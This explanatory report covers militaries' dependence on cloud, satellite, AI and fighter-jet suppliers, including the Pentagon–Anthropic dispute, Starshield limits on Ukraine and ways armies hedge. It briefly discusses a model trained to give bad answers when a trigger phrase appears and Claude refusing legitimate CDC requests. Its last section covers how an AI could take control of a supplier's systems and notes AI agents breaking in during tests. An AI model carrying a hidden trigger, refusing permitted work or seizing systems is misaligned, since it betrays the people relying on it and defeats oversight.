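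The leaked documents also describe a secret signal to alert Israel if a court made one of the companies hand over Israeli data and keep quiet about it. The company would pay Israel a sum based on the telephone code of the country concerned, such as 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1) or 3,900 for Italy (+39). Amazon and Google denied evading their legal obligations. Israeli officials had noted that the demand "might collide" with American law.

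A clause against suspension makes a cut-off expensive but not technically impossible, because Google and Amazon still supply the software that runs the data centres. The contract requires each to work through an Israeli company subject to Israeli law, so an Israeli court could order the service to continue, but the American parent companies would still have to obey a lawful order from Washington. Neither company is known to have tested the clause.

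Israel could get such terms because it was a large paying customer and several companies wanted its business. The winning companies reportedly beat Microsoft to the contract partly because they accepted the terms. Ukraine was receiving pictures that another government had bought, so it had no contract with Maxar to enforce.

### Changing supplier

An army can copy stored data quickly if it has somewhere to put it. Moving 8,000 terabytes in ten days takes a steady 74 gigabits per second, a heavy load but well within the capacity of large data centres. Rebuilding the programs that search the data takes longer, because developers often build them around one supplier's databases and AI tools. By May 2026, eight months after Microsoft's decision, Israeli defence units had moved a significant part of their cloud systems to Amazon and Google, according to estimates cited by Globes. They still used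 Windows and Office, and the ministry was expected to renew its contract with Microsoft on a smaller scale at the end of the year.

An army has much less to move when it changes imagery suppliers than when it changes cloud providers. Analysts can open another company's pictures in the same software, and they keep the ones they have already downloaded. But old pictures don't show where a tank battalion is now, so they need a new supplier at once. That supplier must be willing to sell and must have a satellite passing over the right place, with sharp enough cameras and time to spare for a new customer. Switching from Maxar to Planet would not have helped Ukraine if Washington had asked every American provider to stop, as it did a year later over Iran.

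Timing also made a large difference. After the first article appeared, Unit 8200 had several weeks before Microsoft disabled anything, and it reportedly moved its recordings in that time. The Ukrainians learned they had lost access when they could not log in. If Microsoft had locked the storage on the day of the article, the unit could have lost the recordings unless it had a backup. Giving a customer time to respond to an accusation, as a fair process requires, also gives it time to move its data.

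## Can an AI company switch off or change a model that an army is using?

An AI company can switch off or change a model that runs on its own servers. It usually cannot do either to a copy on an army's computers. Any limits the company trained into that copy still apply, though, and it can decline to supply the next version.

This difference was central to a 2026 legal fight between the Pentagon and Anthropic, an American company. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The Pentagon claimed that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic swore that it had no means of doing so, and the government eventually dropped the claim. One court ruled for Anthropic, but another let the Pentagon exclude Claude, largely because of how Anthropic had trained it.

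### Who holds the file

Claude is a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to answer questions, write code and, when connected to other software, carry out tasks. The trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers. Anyone with the file and enough suitable computers can run it, so control depends mostly on who holds the file.

Customers who use a model on the company's own servers never receive a copy of it. They send prompts and get answers back. The company can block some prompts, swap in a different model or close the account. It can also read the prompts unless it has agreed not to. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that look for harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

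An army can also use a model in a government section of a commercial cloud, a group of data centres that meet official security rules. The cloud company then runs the model, so the army has two suppliers. The AI company may see nothing of how the army uses the model, but the cloud company can cut off services, as Microsoft did to an Israeli intelligence unit.

On an isolated network, the army or its contractor installs the model on computers with no internet connection, so the AI company cannot see what the model is doing or send it instructions.

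The table shows typical arrangements, which a contract could change.

| Where the model runs | Can the AI company see its use? | Can it refuse a request? | Can it replace the model? | Can it end service? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own servers | Yes, unless it has agreed not to look | Yes, immediately | Yes, perhaps without the user noticing | Yes, within minutes |
| Government section of a commercial cloud | Usually only what others pass on | Only through limits delivered with the model | Only with the cloud company's help, and usually after government tests | Not directly, though the cloud company could within minutes |
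| Isolated network | No | Only through limits delivered with the model | Only if the army installs the new one | No, but it can stop support and withhold new versions |

### Limits that travel with the model

During training, a company can teach a model to refuse certain requests. The refusals become part of the model file and remain when it is copied to an isolated network. The company cannot tighten them later without supplying a new model. An army can test for refusals in advance, but they are imprecise, and a model may refuse a legitimate request because it resembles a forbidden one. In 2025, commercial Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

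A limit in a contract depends on the customer keeping its word. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work. Its usage policy banned two uses, but the California court found that Anthropic could not enforce the policy technically and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. Claude Gov does include a program that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the program cannot block anything. The Pentagon could therefore have broken the policy unless the model itself refused. SpaceX, by contrast, can enforce its terms by disconnecting a Starlink dish.

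Live control means filtering prompts, suspending accounts or changing the model while somebody is using it. It requires a connection to the computers that run the model. The Pentagon and Anthropic were negotiating over a contractual limit, but the Pentagon justified its later action partly by alleging that Anthropic had live control.

### Two uses that Anthropic refused

The Pentagon had no recorded complaint about Anthropic's reliability when it expanded its use of Claude. It granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) also lists weapons development as a permitted use.

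That autumn, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, officials told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services.

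Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the two bans. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could do great harm. On surveillance, he argued that AI made things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The Pentagon could test the claim about reliability for itself. The argument about surveillance is mostly about what the law should forbid, on which engineers have no special authority.

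Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's undisputed account, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

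### The Defense Production Act as a threat

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, lets the president require companies to give government orders priority. Hegseth never used it against Anthropic, and by 27 February the administration had apparently dropped the idea, according to an article in Lawfare. So no court has decided whether the act can force an AI company to change its terms.

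A valid order might have overridden the contract, and the Pentagon could then have used the existing model as it wished, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its policy. But the order could not have removed refusals already trained into the model. That would have required retraining, and the people best able to do it worked for Anthropic, the company being compelled.

The threat also weakened the government's later case. Hegseth had offered both the act and the supply-chain label as responses to the same refusal, although using the act would have implied that the military needed Anthropic and the label implied that the company was too dangerous to keep. The California court treated this as evidence that he did not really fear sabotage.

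### The ban

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out, and threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during that time. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

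Some civilian agencies, including the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal employment, cut off Claude within hours. The Pentagon gave its departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Its networks were harder to change, and contractors had built Claude into some of the products they supplied.

On 3 March Hegseth signed the formal designation, the first applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). He relied on two laws that let the Pentagon exclude risky suppliers. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. It did not receive one of the written determinations until 19 March, according to the brief it filed in Washington (Anthropic, 2026).

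Negotiations continued after the designation. On 2 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote the memorandum in which he called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. Two days later he told Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here."

### Could Anthropic disable Claude during an operation?

Michael's four-page memorandum was the government's whole written justification. It warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during combat. It also said the model might degrade as Anthropic introduced new data and could contain "hidden biases or backdoors".

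Anthropic answered in sworn statements that once it gives the model file to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model or see the prompts. The deployed file does not change by itself. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test the replacement before anyone uses it in operations, and Anthropic does not run or supervise those tests.

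Anthropic made these statements while defending its business, but the government had the model on its own systems and was well placed to contradict them, and it did not. The California court found that the government's record contained no explanation of how Anthropic could reach a deployed model. The government then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings people cannot fully interpret.

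The concession does not rule out every kind of sabotage. A supplier could in theory train a model to work normally until a particular phrase appeared in its input, and then give bad answers. The Pentagon's testers would probably miss this because, as with a hidden command in the F-35, nobody can try every input. The supplier would not need a connection to the model, only somebody to put the phrase into a document that the model would process. But there is no evidence that Anthropic did this, and the same worry applies to every AI supplier.

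Michael also objected to two things unrelated to remote access. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them "in real time" for an exception to one of the bans. Anthropic could not have enforced such a rule, but a commander who obeyed the contract would still have had to wait for the company to respond. This was probably the Pentagon's strongest practical complaint, though it concerned exceptions to the two bans, not ordinary operations.

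Michael's other complaint was that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation while talking to a contractor. RedState reports that press articles in the court record identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. In its ruling, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback*, the appeals court described alarm at the Pentagon and the contractor, and doubts about whether Anthropic might make the software "stop working". Michael identified no attempt to stop the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in it. Still, the question might well have alarmed a contractor who did not know what Anthropic was technically able to do.

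### Two courts, two definitions of risk

Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The relevant law defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She found that openly insisting on contract terms did not make Anthropic an adversary, and that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. She noted that officials were still discussing work with Anthropic on a newer model, Mythos. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier, but could not order its contractors to boycott Anthropic.

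On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, a 2018 law that covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic's training manipulated Claude because it stopped the model from performing certain tasks. He had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions, but the law applied based on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

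By then the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority did not need that claim, because they considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and might supply updates.

The majority was right that a supplier can influence a model without remote access. An army that wants the newest version has to take what the company has trained, much as an F-35 operator depends on the next mission data file. But the army can test the new model first and keep the old one if it dislikes the results, so the company has little power to interfere this way during a battle.

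Some of the majority's evidence was also weak. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency. This appears to be the CDC incident, which involved the commercial model and which Anthropic had helped resolve. It shows that refusals can interfere with legitimate work, but not that the Pentagon's version would refuse orders.

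The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the 2018 law also required malicious intent. Without that requirement, the law applies very broadly, because training a model to refuse any request counts as manipulation under the majority's reading. Anthropic told the court that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

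Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The request was still pending on 20 November, and Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is allowed to keep Claude out of its own systems and contracts, but Judge Lin's injunction still blocks the wider ban.

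### What other companies accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised Anthropic's concerns and would never hold a "veto power" over the department. His January instruction applied to every AI contract, so new suppliers had little room to bargain.

Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, which reportedly included a "safety layer". In a leaked message to his staff, Amodei called this "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about it. He was angry and had just lost a customer to OpenAI, so his description is poor evidence of what the contract says. A safety layer could be a meaningful limit if OpenAI ran it on its own servers and could block requests, but much less so if the Pentagon controlled it. A company could therefore accept "all lawful uses" on paper and still have more control over the model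 in use than Anthropic had by banning two uses.

Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The September ruling gives the Pentagon a way to enforce its demand against American companies as well as foreign ones. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that officials could now use the 2018 law against a domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with the government's stated needs. A company that refuses a term in negotiations with the Pentagon might therefore lose more than the contract.

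### Who should set the limits?

The best argument for the Pentagon is that elected leaders and the officers under them are accountable for how the country fights, and a company's executives are not. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to an essential supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. A commander also has to know before an operation what the equipment will do. An agreed ban on certain uses is at least predictable, but its wording may be unclear in a case nobody foresaw, and the company might read it differently from the commander.

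Anthropic's best argument is that a manufacturer should be able to say what its product is unfit for. It has seen how Claude fails in tests, and an army in a hurry may overestimate the model. Restricting use to what is "lawful" is also a weak limit where the law is old or vague, especially if the government's own lawyers decide in secret what the law means. Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and the company's lawyer told the appeals court that the government could simply decline to buy the model, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

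Both arguments are compatible with letting either side end the contract, as long as the army can get a good enough model from another company. If only one company had such a model, its contract terms would in effect become national policy. If every company accepted all lawful uses, the law would set the only limits, and Congress would have to decide whether they were enough.

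## How do armies protect themselves against a supplier's cut-off?

An army can limit the harm from a supplier's cut-off, though it usually can't prevent one. It can keep a second supplier ready, do some of the supplier's work itself, sign a contract that makes a cut-off slower or more expensive, or use weapons that need no outside link after launch. Ukraine was using partial substitutes for Starshield within about a month of the October 2026 speed cap. A full replacement would take years, since the EU's planned rival to Starlink is not due to launch its first satellites until 2029.

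### Ukraine's workarounds

On 17 November 2026 Ukrainian missiles and drones brought down an arch of the Crimean Bridge, which links occupied Crimea to Russia. An officer who took part told The Times that the operation used neither Starlink nor Starshield, according to Meduza's *Ukraine carried out Crimean Bridge strike without Starlink* (2026). LB.ua's *Times* (2026) reported that drones instead relayed radio signals to the missiles so they would hit chosen points on the bridge. The Financial Times called these drones "flying modems" and said they kept operators in contact with the missiles over hundreds of kilometres, according to UA.News' *Ukraine Used Drone Modems to Strike the Crimean Bridge*.

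An army can extend a radio link with relay drones without needing a foreign company's approval. The higher an antenna is, the farther its signal can travel before the Earth's curve blocks it. The distance to the radio horizon, in kilometres, is about 4.1 times the square root of the antenna's height in metres, so a drone at 3,000 metres can reach a low-flying missile about 225 km away, and two drones at that height can reach each other across 450 km. However, the drones have to stay in the air throughout the attack, and the enemy may break the link by shooting one down.

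The officer's account needs some caution. IBTimes UK's *Putin's $4B Crimean Bridge Span Crashes Into the Sea* notes that The Times did not name him and that no independent source had confirmed what he said. He also had an interest in telling Washington that its restrictions had failed. Even if his account is accurate, the attack took weeks to prepare, and Ukraine first destroyed air defences, radars and jamming equipment along the route, whereas an interceptor crew chasing a jet-powered drone has only minutes. Delo.ua's *Выйти из орбиты Маска* similarly notes that creating a link for one operation is a different task from supplying thousands of users every day.

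Fire Point, a Ukrainian company that says its Flamingo cruise missiles hit the bridge, has also found a way around the limits. Its chief executive, Iryna Terekh, said the workaround provided only 15 to 20 per cent of Starshield's capabilities and could not match it on cost or scale, according to UA.News' *Ukraine Has Found a Way to Bypass Restrictions*. She did not explain how it worked. She was also asking SpaceX to extend Starshield coverage 200 to 300 km into Russia, so she had a reason to stress the workaround's weaknesses.

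Front-line units had other fallbacks. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) reports that one drone battalion said "We all knew that sooner or later this day would come" and described the situation as complex but under control. According to HeadTopics' *Starshield-Drosselung*, Dmytro Rohoziuk, who commands Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps, said his troops could use other systems but could not easily replace Starshield. The same article mentions mesh networks, in which each radio passes on its neighbours' messages, so no central operator could switch the network off.

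Crews can also keep the satellite terminal on the ground, as they do with the Sting interceptor, but then the drone can't fly beyond radio range. *Major Ukrainian Arms Maker Rethinking Future Reliance On Starlink* (Altman, 2026) found "massive drawbacks" in every alternative.

### Other satellite networks

The nearest substitute for Starlink is OneWeb, which belongs to the French company Eutelsat. It has about 600 satellites in low orbit and thousands of terminals in Ukraine, according to Defence24's *Ukraine wants a European Starlink. Europe already has an alternative*. Ukrainian soldiers reportedly used it in combat during their seven-month occupation of part of Russia's Kursk region, where Starlink was unavailable.

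The main weakness of Eutelsat's satellite network is its capacity. The Kyiv Independent's *China is more likely than the EU to replace Starlink* reports that each satellite provides 7.2 gigabits per second and that only one is over Ukraine. At best, that would carry about 1,400 video streams of 5 megabits per second for the entire country, leaving no capacity for civilians. Eutelsat's chief executive has said that customers have already contracted for all the available capacity in Ukraine.

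Starlink dishes cannot connect to OneWeb, so the army would also have to buy new terminals. Christian von der Ropp, a satellite consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *As Ukraine struggles with Starlink and US satellite data*, thinks the cost, weight, bulk and power consumption of OneWeb terminals limit their use at the front. One fixed OneWeb kit sold in North America costs $13,200 plus $300 a month, according to Delo.ua. A year of Starlink's Ukrainian business plan with 100 gigabytes of priority data costs about 29,800 hryvnias (well under $1,000), excluding the dish.

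In February 2026 Eutelsat and the antenna maker Intellian presented a portable kit for soldiers, but it may still be too bulky for a fast drone. Bulk is also dangerous on the ground. In 2022 Russian forces took an hour and a half to find a satellite antenna and start firing at it. They apparently now need about four minutes, according to an industry executive cited in Reim's *Why Finding A Backup To Starlink In Ukraine Is So Difficult*.

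European governments began paying for alternatives well before the October cap. Germany was funding Eutelsat's satellite internet service in Ukraine by April 2025, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Germany funds Eutelsat internet in Ukraine as Musk tensions rise*. Eutelsat hoped to have 5,000 to 10,000 terminals there fairly soon, while Starlink had about 50,000, according to Techdirt's *Germany, Ukraine Start Ramping Up Use Of European Starlink Alternative* (2025). The head of the Spanish satellite operator Hisdesat doubted that anyone could match the numbers Starlink had built up over years, according to Mohylevets, in *FT*.

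The EU has two satellite projects of its own. The first, GOVSATCOM, began operating in January 2026 and pools capacity on existing European satellites for approved governments and armed forces. Ukraine should get access from 2027, according to *EU defense commissioner* (Vivdych, 2026). But armies cannot use it to control drones, according to a BBC analysis in Proto Thema's *Αγωνία στην Ουκρανία μετά την επίθεση Μασκ για το Starlink*, so it would mostly help headquarters and ministries. The second, IRIS², will be a new constellation. In August 2026 the European Commission and the companies building it agreed to expand it to 348 satellites, about 3 per cent of Starlink's current number.

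*Telesat Lightspeed could give Ukraine a Starlink backup* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) reports that Canada's Telesat is building a satellite constellation called Lightspeed and is ready to share it with Ukraine. Telesat has a Canadian contract worth CA$2.3 billion. Germany is also developing a military constellation.

| Network | Satellites | Known cost | Service | Main shortfall for small, fast terminals |
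|---|---|---|---|---|
| OneWeb | About 600 | $16,800 for one fixed kit's first year | Now, but no spare capacity in Ukraine | Heavy terminals and little bandwidth |
| GOVSATCOM | Uses existing ones | Varies with the capacity that members contribute | Since January 2026, with Ukraine expected in 2027 | No drone control |
| IRIS² | 348 planned | €10.6 billion for an earlier plan of about 290 | First launches in 2029 | Nothing in orbit to use yet |
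| Telesat Lightspeed | 198 in the company's 2025 plan | CA$2.3 billion for the Canadian contract | Late 2027 in the same plan | Designed mainly for businesses and governments with larger antennas |

Ukraine also wants its own satellite communications system, and its armed forces have announced a Space Policy Directorate to develop one, according to Lapaiev (2025), in *Ukraine Prioritizes Developing National Satellite Communications System*. A Ukrainian company, Stetman, is working on a system called UASAT-NANO, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX limits Starlink service for Ukraine’s high-speed military drones without prior warning*. heise online's *US drones dependent on Starlink, Ukraine seeks its own path* describes a plan to buy satellites abroad and launch them on Ukrainian rockets released from aircraft. In two tests, one rocket climbed past 100 km, the usual boundary of space, but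 launching a satellite takes far more speed. A rocket released at 8 km needs about 1.3 km per second to coast up to 100 km, and nearly 8 km per second to stay in orbit.

Older satellite services can serve as a backup for some jobs. KA-SAT connects Ukrainian offices, but its satellite is about 36,000 km up, so a pilot's command and the returning picture would together take nearly half a second. An interceptor flying at 450 km/h covers 60 metres in that time. Iridium's portable device carries at most 88 kilobits per second, which is enough for a voice call but far too little for normal video.

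There is no second supplier for missile warning. Europe has no equivalent of the American satellites that detect the heat of a launch, according to Marc DeVore of the think tank Chatham House. On 14 October President Zelensky said that for two nights Ukraine's partners had given it no warning of ballistic missiles fired at Kyiv, although President Trump insisted that the United States was still sharing intelligence.

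European officials reacted to the Starshield cap mainly by calling for their own systems. On 14 October Andrius Kubilius, the EU's defence commissioner, said that Europe was "quite dependent on American space capabilities" and had to develop its own. In November he added that Starlink could lose trust if it broke contracts that European countries were paying for. Poland alone spent almost 323 million zlotys on Starlink terminals and service for Ukraine from 2022 to 2024. Investors expected more European spending, and Eutelsat's shares rose sharply on the day the cap became public.

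### Doing more of the work at home

A country can also take over some of the work that keeps its equipment useful. For the F-35, it would need the right to install its own software, a laboratory for threat data and permission to repair sealed parts. Israel has some of these rights because it negotiated them early. A country that has already bought its jets has less bargaining power, and even with these rights it would need several years to train programmers and mechanics.

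Even the Pentagon finds it difficult to win the right to repair its equipment. In April 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told the US Army to seek this right in its contracts. Both houses of Congress then put right-to-repair provisions into their versions of the annual defence bill, but negotiators dropped them from the final text in December after manufacturers lobbied against them. A right to repair is also of little use without manuals, tools and a source of parts.

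Stockpiling parts is simpler, and an army can start at once. Two years' supply gives it up to two years to find another source, but it has to pay for everything in advance, and some parts will be obsolete before anyone needs them. Keeping local copies of data is much cheaper. Analysts can save satellite pictures, mechanics can save maintenance records, and an army can run an AI model on its own computers.

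A country that makes its own weapons can choose their targets without a foreign government's approval. The Insider expects this to be a main benefit of Ukrainian ballistic missiles. Terekh said that Fire Point's FP-7, with a range of up to 250 km, had passed its first combat test, and that the 850-km FP-9 should have its first combat test by the end of 2026. Ukraine could fire these missiles without foreign permission, although it may still depend on imported electronics to build them.

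### What a contract can promise

A contract can make it harder for a supplier to close a satellite link, but cannot prevent it. A useful contract for Starshield would state where and at what speeds terminals must work, require written notice before any change, and give the customer access to the log of changes. With those terms, Ukraine would have known within hours whether the cap was deliberate.

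Contract penalties deter a cut-off only if they are large. Suppose a terminal costs $5,000 a month and the supplier refunds only the days of lost service. A ten-day cut-off would cost the supplier about $1,700, much less than the price of many drones that crash when their links fail. Israel's cloud contract with Google and Amazon reportedly forbids the companies from suspending service at all, but few customers have the bargaining power to get such a term.

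Ukraine has a weaker position because its Starshield agreement is with the United States, which buys the service from SpaceX. If SpaceX breaks its contract, it is up to Washington to object, and Washington may have wanted the change. Germany reportedly pays for the service but has no obvious power to enforce the contract. Militarnyi cites a report that the current contract lasts until April 2027, while Delo.ua says mid-2027. Ukraine's chargé d'affaires in Washington has called for early talks on an extension, which would be the natural time for Ukraine to ask for advance notice of any cut-off and for guaranteed speeds.

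Some customers ask a supplier to place its source code in escrow, with a third party who releases it if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops providing support. This suits a program that the customer can run and fix on its own, such as one for planning missions. It would be nearly useless for Starlink, because the code can't carry traffic without the satellites. Export law would normally still apply to the code for American weapons, wherever it was kept.

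Under the US Space Force's Commercial Augmentation Space Reserve, companies agree in peacetime to provide services in a crisis, much as American airlines promise aircraft to the military. YAC News reports in *Militaries' reliance on SpaceX leaves wartime communications in one company's hands* (2026) that the reserve excludes communications and has so far put only space-monitoring companies under contract. YAC News is a small outlet, though it says it used procurement filings. If it is right, the reserve does not cover the service for which American forces had the least choice of supplier during the Iran war. Adding communications would help those forces, but not necessarily Ukraine, whose service Washington could still restrict.

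### Weapons that need no link

Some weapons avoid the problem because they do not use satellites. A fibre-optic drone trails a thin glass thread that carries its video and the pilot's commands, so neither a jammer nor a satellite company can interrupt the signal. Most of these drones fly 10 to 20 km, and some go considerably further, but the weight of the spool reduces the explosives they can carry, and the thread can snag or break. They cannot replace a strike drone that flies 100 km or an interceptor that has to manoeuvre at high speed. Much of the fibre comes from China, so an army that relies on it still depends on a foreign supplier, though fibre it has already stockpiled will keep working if deliveries stop.

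Onboard guidance works over longer distances. A drone can follow a planned route, compare the ground below with stored pictures to correct its position, and use its camera to steer towards the target at the end. This works well against fixed targets such as Russian refineries, which Ukraine has kept striking without Starlink. It is harder to use against a lorry, which may have moved, or against anything that could be civilian, because nobody can watch the live picture and call off the attack.

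An interceptor could also carry its own sensor and chase a target without a pilot, as air-defence missiles do. The speed cap would then not affect it, but it would cost more than a drone with a camera, and Ukraine needs large numbers of cheap interceptors.

### Fighter orders in 2025

In 2025, fear of American control changed what politicians said about fighter jets more than what they bought. In March Rasmus Jarlov, who chaired the Danish parliament's defence committee, said he regretted his part in choosing the F-35. He could imagine the United States demanding Greenland and threatening to disable Denmark's weapons if it refused. In October the Danish government announced that it would buy 16 more F-35s, for a total of 43. It evidently decided that a larger fleet of one type was worth the risk. In September it had chosen a Franco-Italian air-defence system over the American Patriot, but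 it gave delivery time and price as its reasons.

Spain ruled out the F-35 in August 2025 and limited its choice to the Eurofighter and a future fighter planned with France and Germany. The government wanted to spend most of its new defence money in Europe, for industrial as much as political reasons. The decision left the Spanish navy without a successor to its ageing Harrier jets, because the F-35B was the only new fighter that could land vertically on its ship.

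Switzerland decided in December 2025 to buy fewer than the 36 F-35s it had planned, because their expected cost had risen and the government wanted to stay within the six billion francs that voters had approved. Portugal's defence minister had publicly expressed concern about American control, but his country had not ordered any F-35s and had not chosen a replacement for its F-16s by the end of 2025.

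Canada had the most mixed reasons for reconsidering the F-35. Prime Minister Mark Carney ordered a review of the planned purchase of 88 jets in March 2025, during a dispute with President Trump over tariffs and Canadian sovereignty. In June the auditor general reported that the estimated cost had risen from CA$19 billion to CA$27.7 billion. Saab, the Swedish maker of the rival Gripen, offered to build aircraft in Canada, which would bring jobs. Canada had committed money for its first 16 F-35s, and the review was still open at the end of the year. Switching to the Gripen would not have ended American control, since its engine is American and needs export approval from Washington.

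### What independence costs, and how long it takes

Duplication is the most obvious cost of adding a second supplier. Ukraine has about 200,000 Starlink terminals, and at the North American price, even 10,000 OneWeb kits would cost $132 million before subscriptions. Crews would also have to train on both systems and maintain both. Steptoe's *Europe's space race push for autonomy to bring new costs and divisions* says European taxpayers would pay for much of any new constellations, but it also warns that failing to invest could entrench Europe's dependence on American companies.

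An army that makes itself independent of a supplier may also find it harder to fight alongside its allies. F-35s from different countries can exchange data directly, while a mixed fleet needs additional links and may share less data. Allies may have the same problem if each country builds its own satellite network with its own terminals and encryption.

An army that stops relying on a supplier's permission may also lose the ability to disable equipment that the enemy has captured or smuggled in, as Russia's Starlink terminals were disabled in February 2026. If Ukraine ran its own network, it could still block lost terminals. But if it left Starlink, SpaceX would have less reason to maintain Ukraine's list of approved dishes, and Russian troops might regain access to the service.

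How long it takes an army to protect itself depends on how much independence it wants. Ukraine could prepare relay drones for a single raid in weeks. Better contract terms and access to GOVSATCOM might come in 2027, along with more OneWeb terminals if Eutelsat can find the capacity. Ihor Zhovkva, the deputy head of Zelensky's office, expects progress on a European alternative within five years. After its first launches in 2029, IRIS² will need time to launch the rest of its satellites and supply terminals, so a European network that could carry most of an army's traffic is unlikely before the early 2030s. Even then, it might not handle small, fast drones as well as Starlink does. Via Satellite's *Is Europe Moving Fast Enough to Close its Space Defense Gaps?* suggests that this pace may be too slow, given how fast Russia is producing weapons. A new European fighter would take longer still.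 When Spain turned down the F-35, the aircraft it was planning with France and Germany was not due until about 2040.

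## How could an AI come to control a supplier's systems?

An AI could gain control of a supplier's systems if the company gave it the job of running them, if it broke in, or if a few executives used it in place of staff who might refuse an order. Nobody has shown that any of this has happened at a company that runs equipment for an army. The nearest precedents are an AI that answers Starlink's phones, a Russian attack on a satellite network in 2022, and several break-ins by AI agents during tests in 2026.

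However the AI got in, it would have to reach the supplier's management network, the internal systems that authorise, configure and update equipment in the field.

### Handing over the work

Ordinary software already runs Starlink from moment to moment, matching dishes to satellites and steering them around debris without waiting for a person. These programs follow rules that engineers wrote. An AI agent has more freedom because it receives a goal, works out the steps with a language model and uses other software to carry them out. If SpaceX let an agent set speed limits or edit the list of approved dishes, the agent would make decisions that affect a battle.

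SpaceX took over xAI, the developer of the Grok AI models, in February 2026. Elon Musk's announcement focused on building data centres in orbit (Isidore, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX acquires xAI, merging his two most ambitious companies*). A Nevada corporate filing made SpaceX the "managing member" of xAI's holding company, according to BetaNews' *SpaceX absorbs xAI in $1.25T merger ahead of record IPO* (2026). The same article says the Pentagon had begun using Grok to analyse military intelligence databases, so one company now supplies American forces with both satellite links and an AI model. xAI became SpaceXAI in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*).

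The merger has not visibly changed who operates Starlink's network. The most detailed source is SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in May before selling shares to the public. SpaceX wrote there that its AI business "is being integrated into our organization" and reported its results separately from those of the connectivity business, which includes Starlink. Separate accounts are weak evidence of separate computer systems, because an AI team with its own budget might still be able to log in to Starlink's controls.

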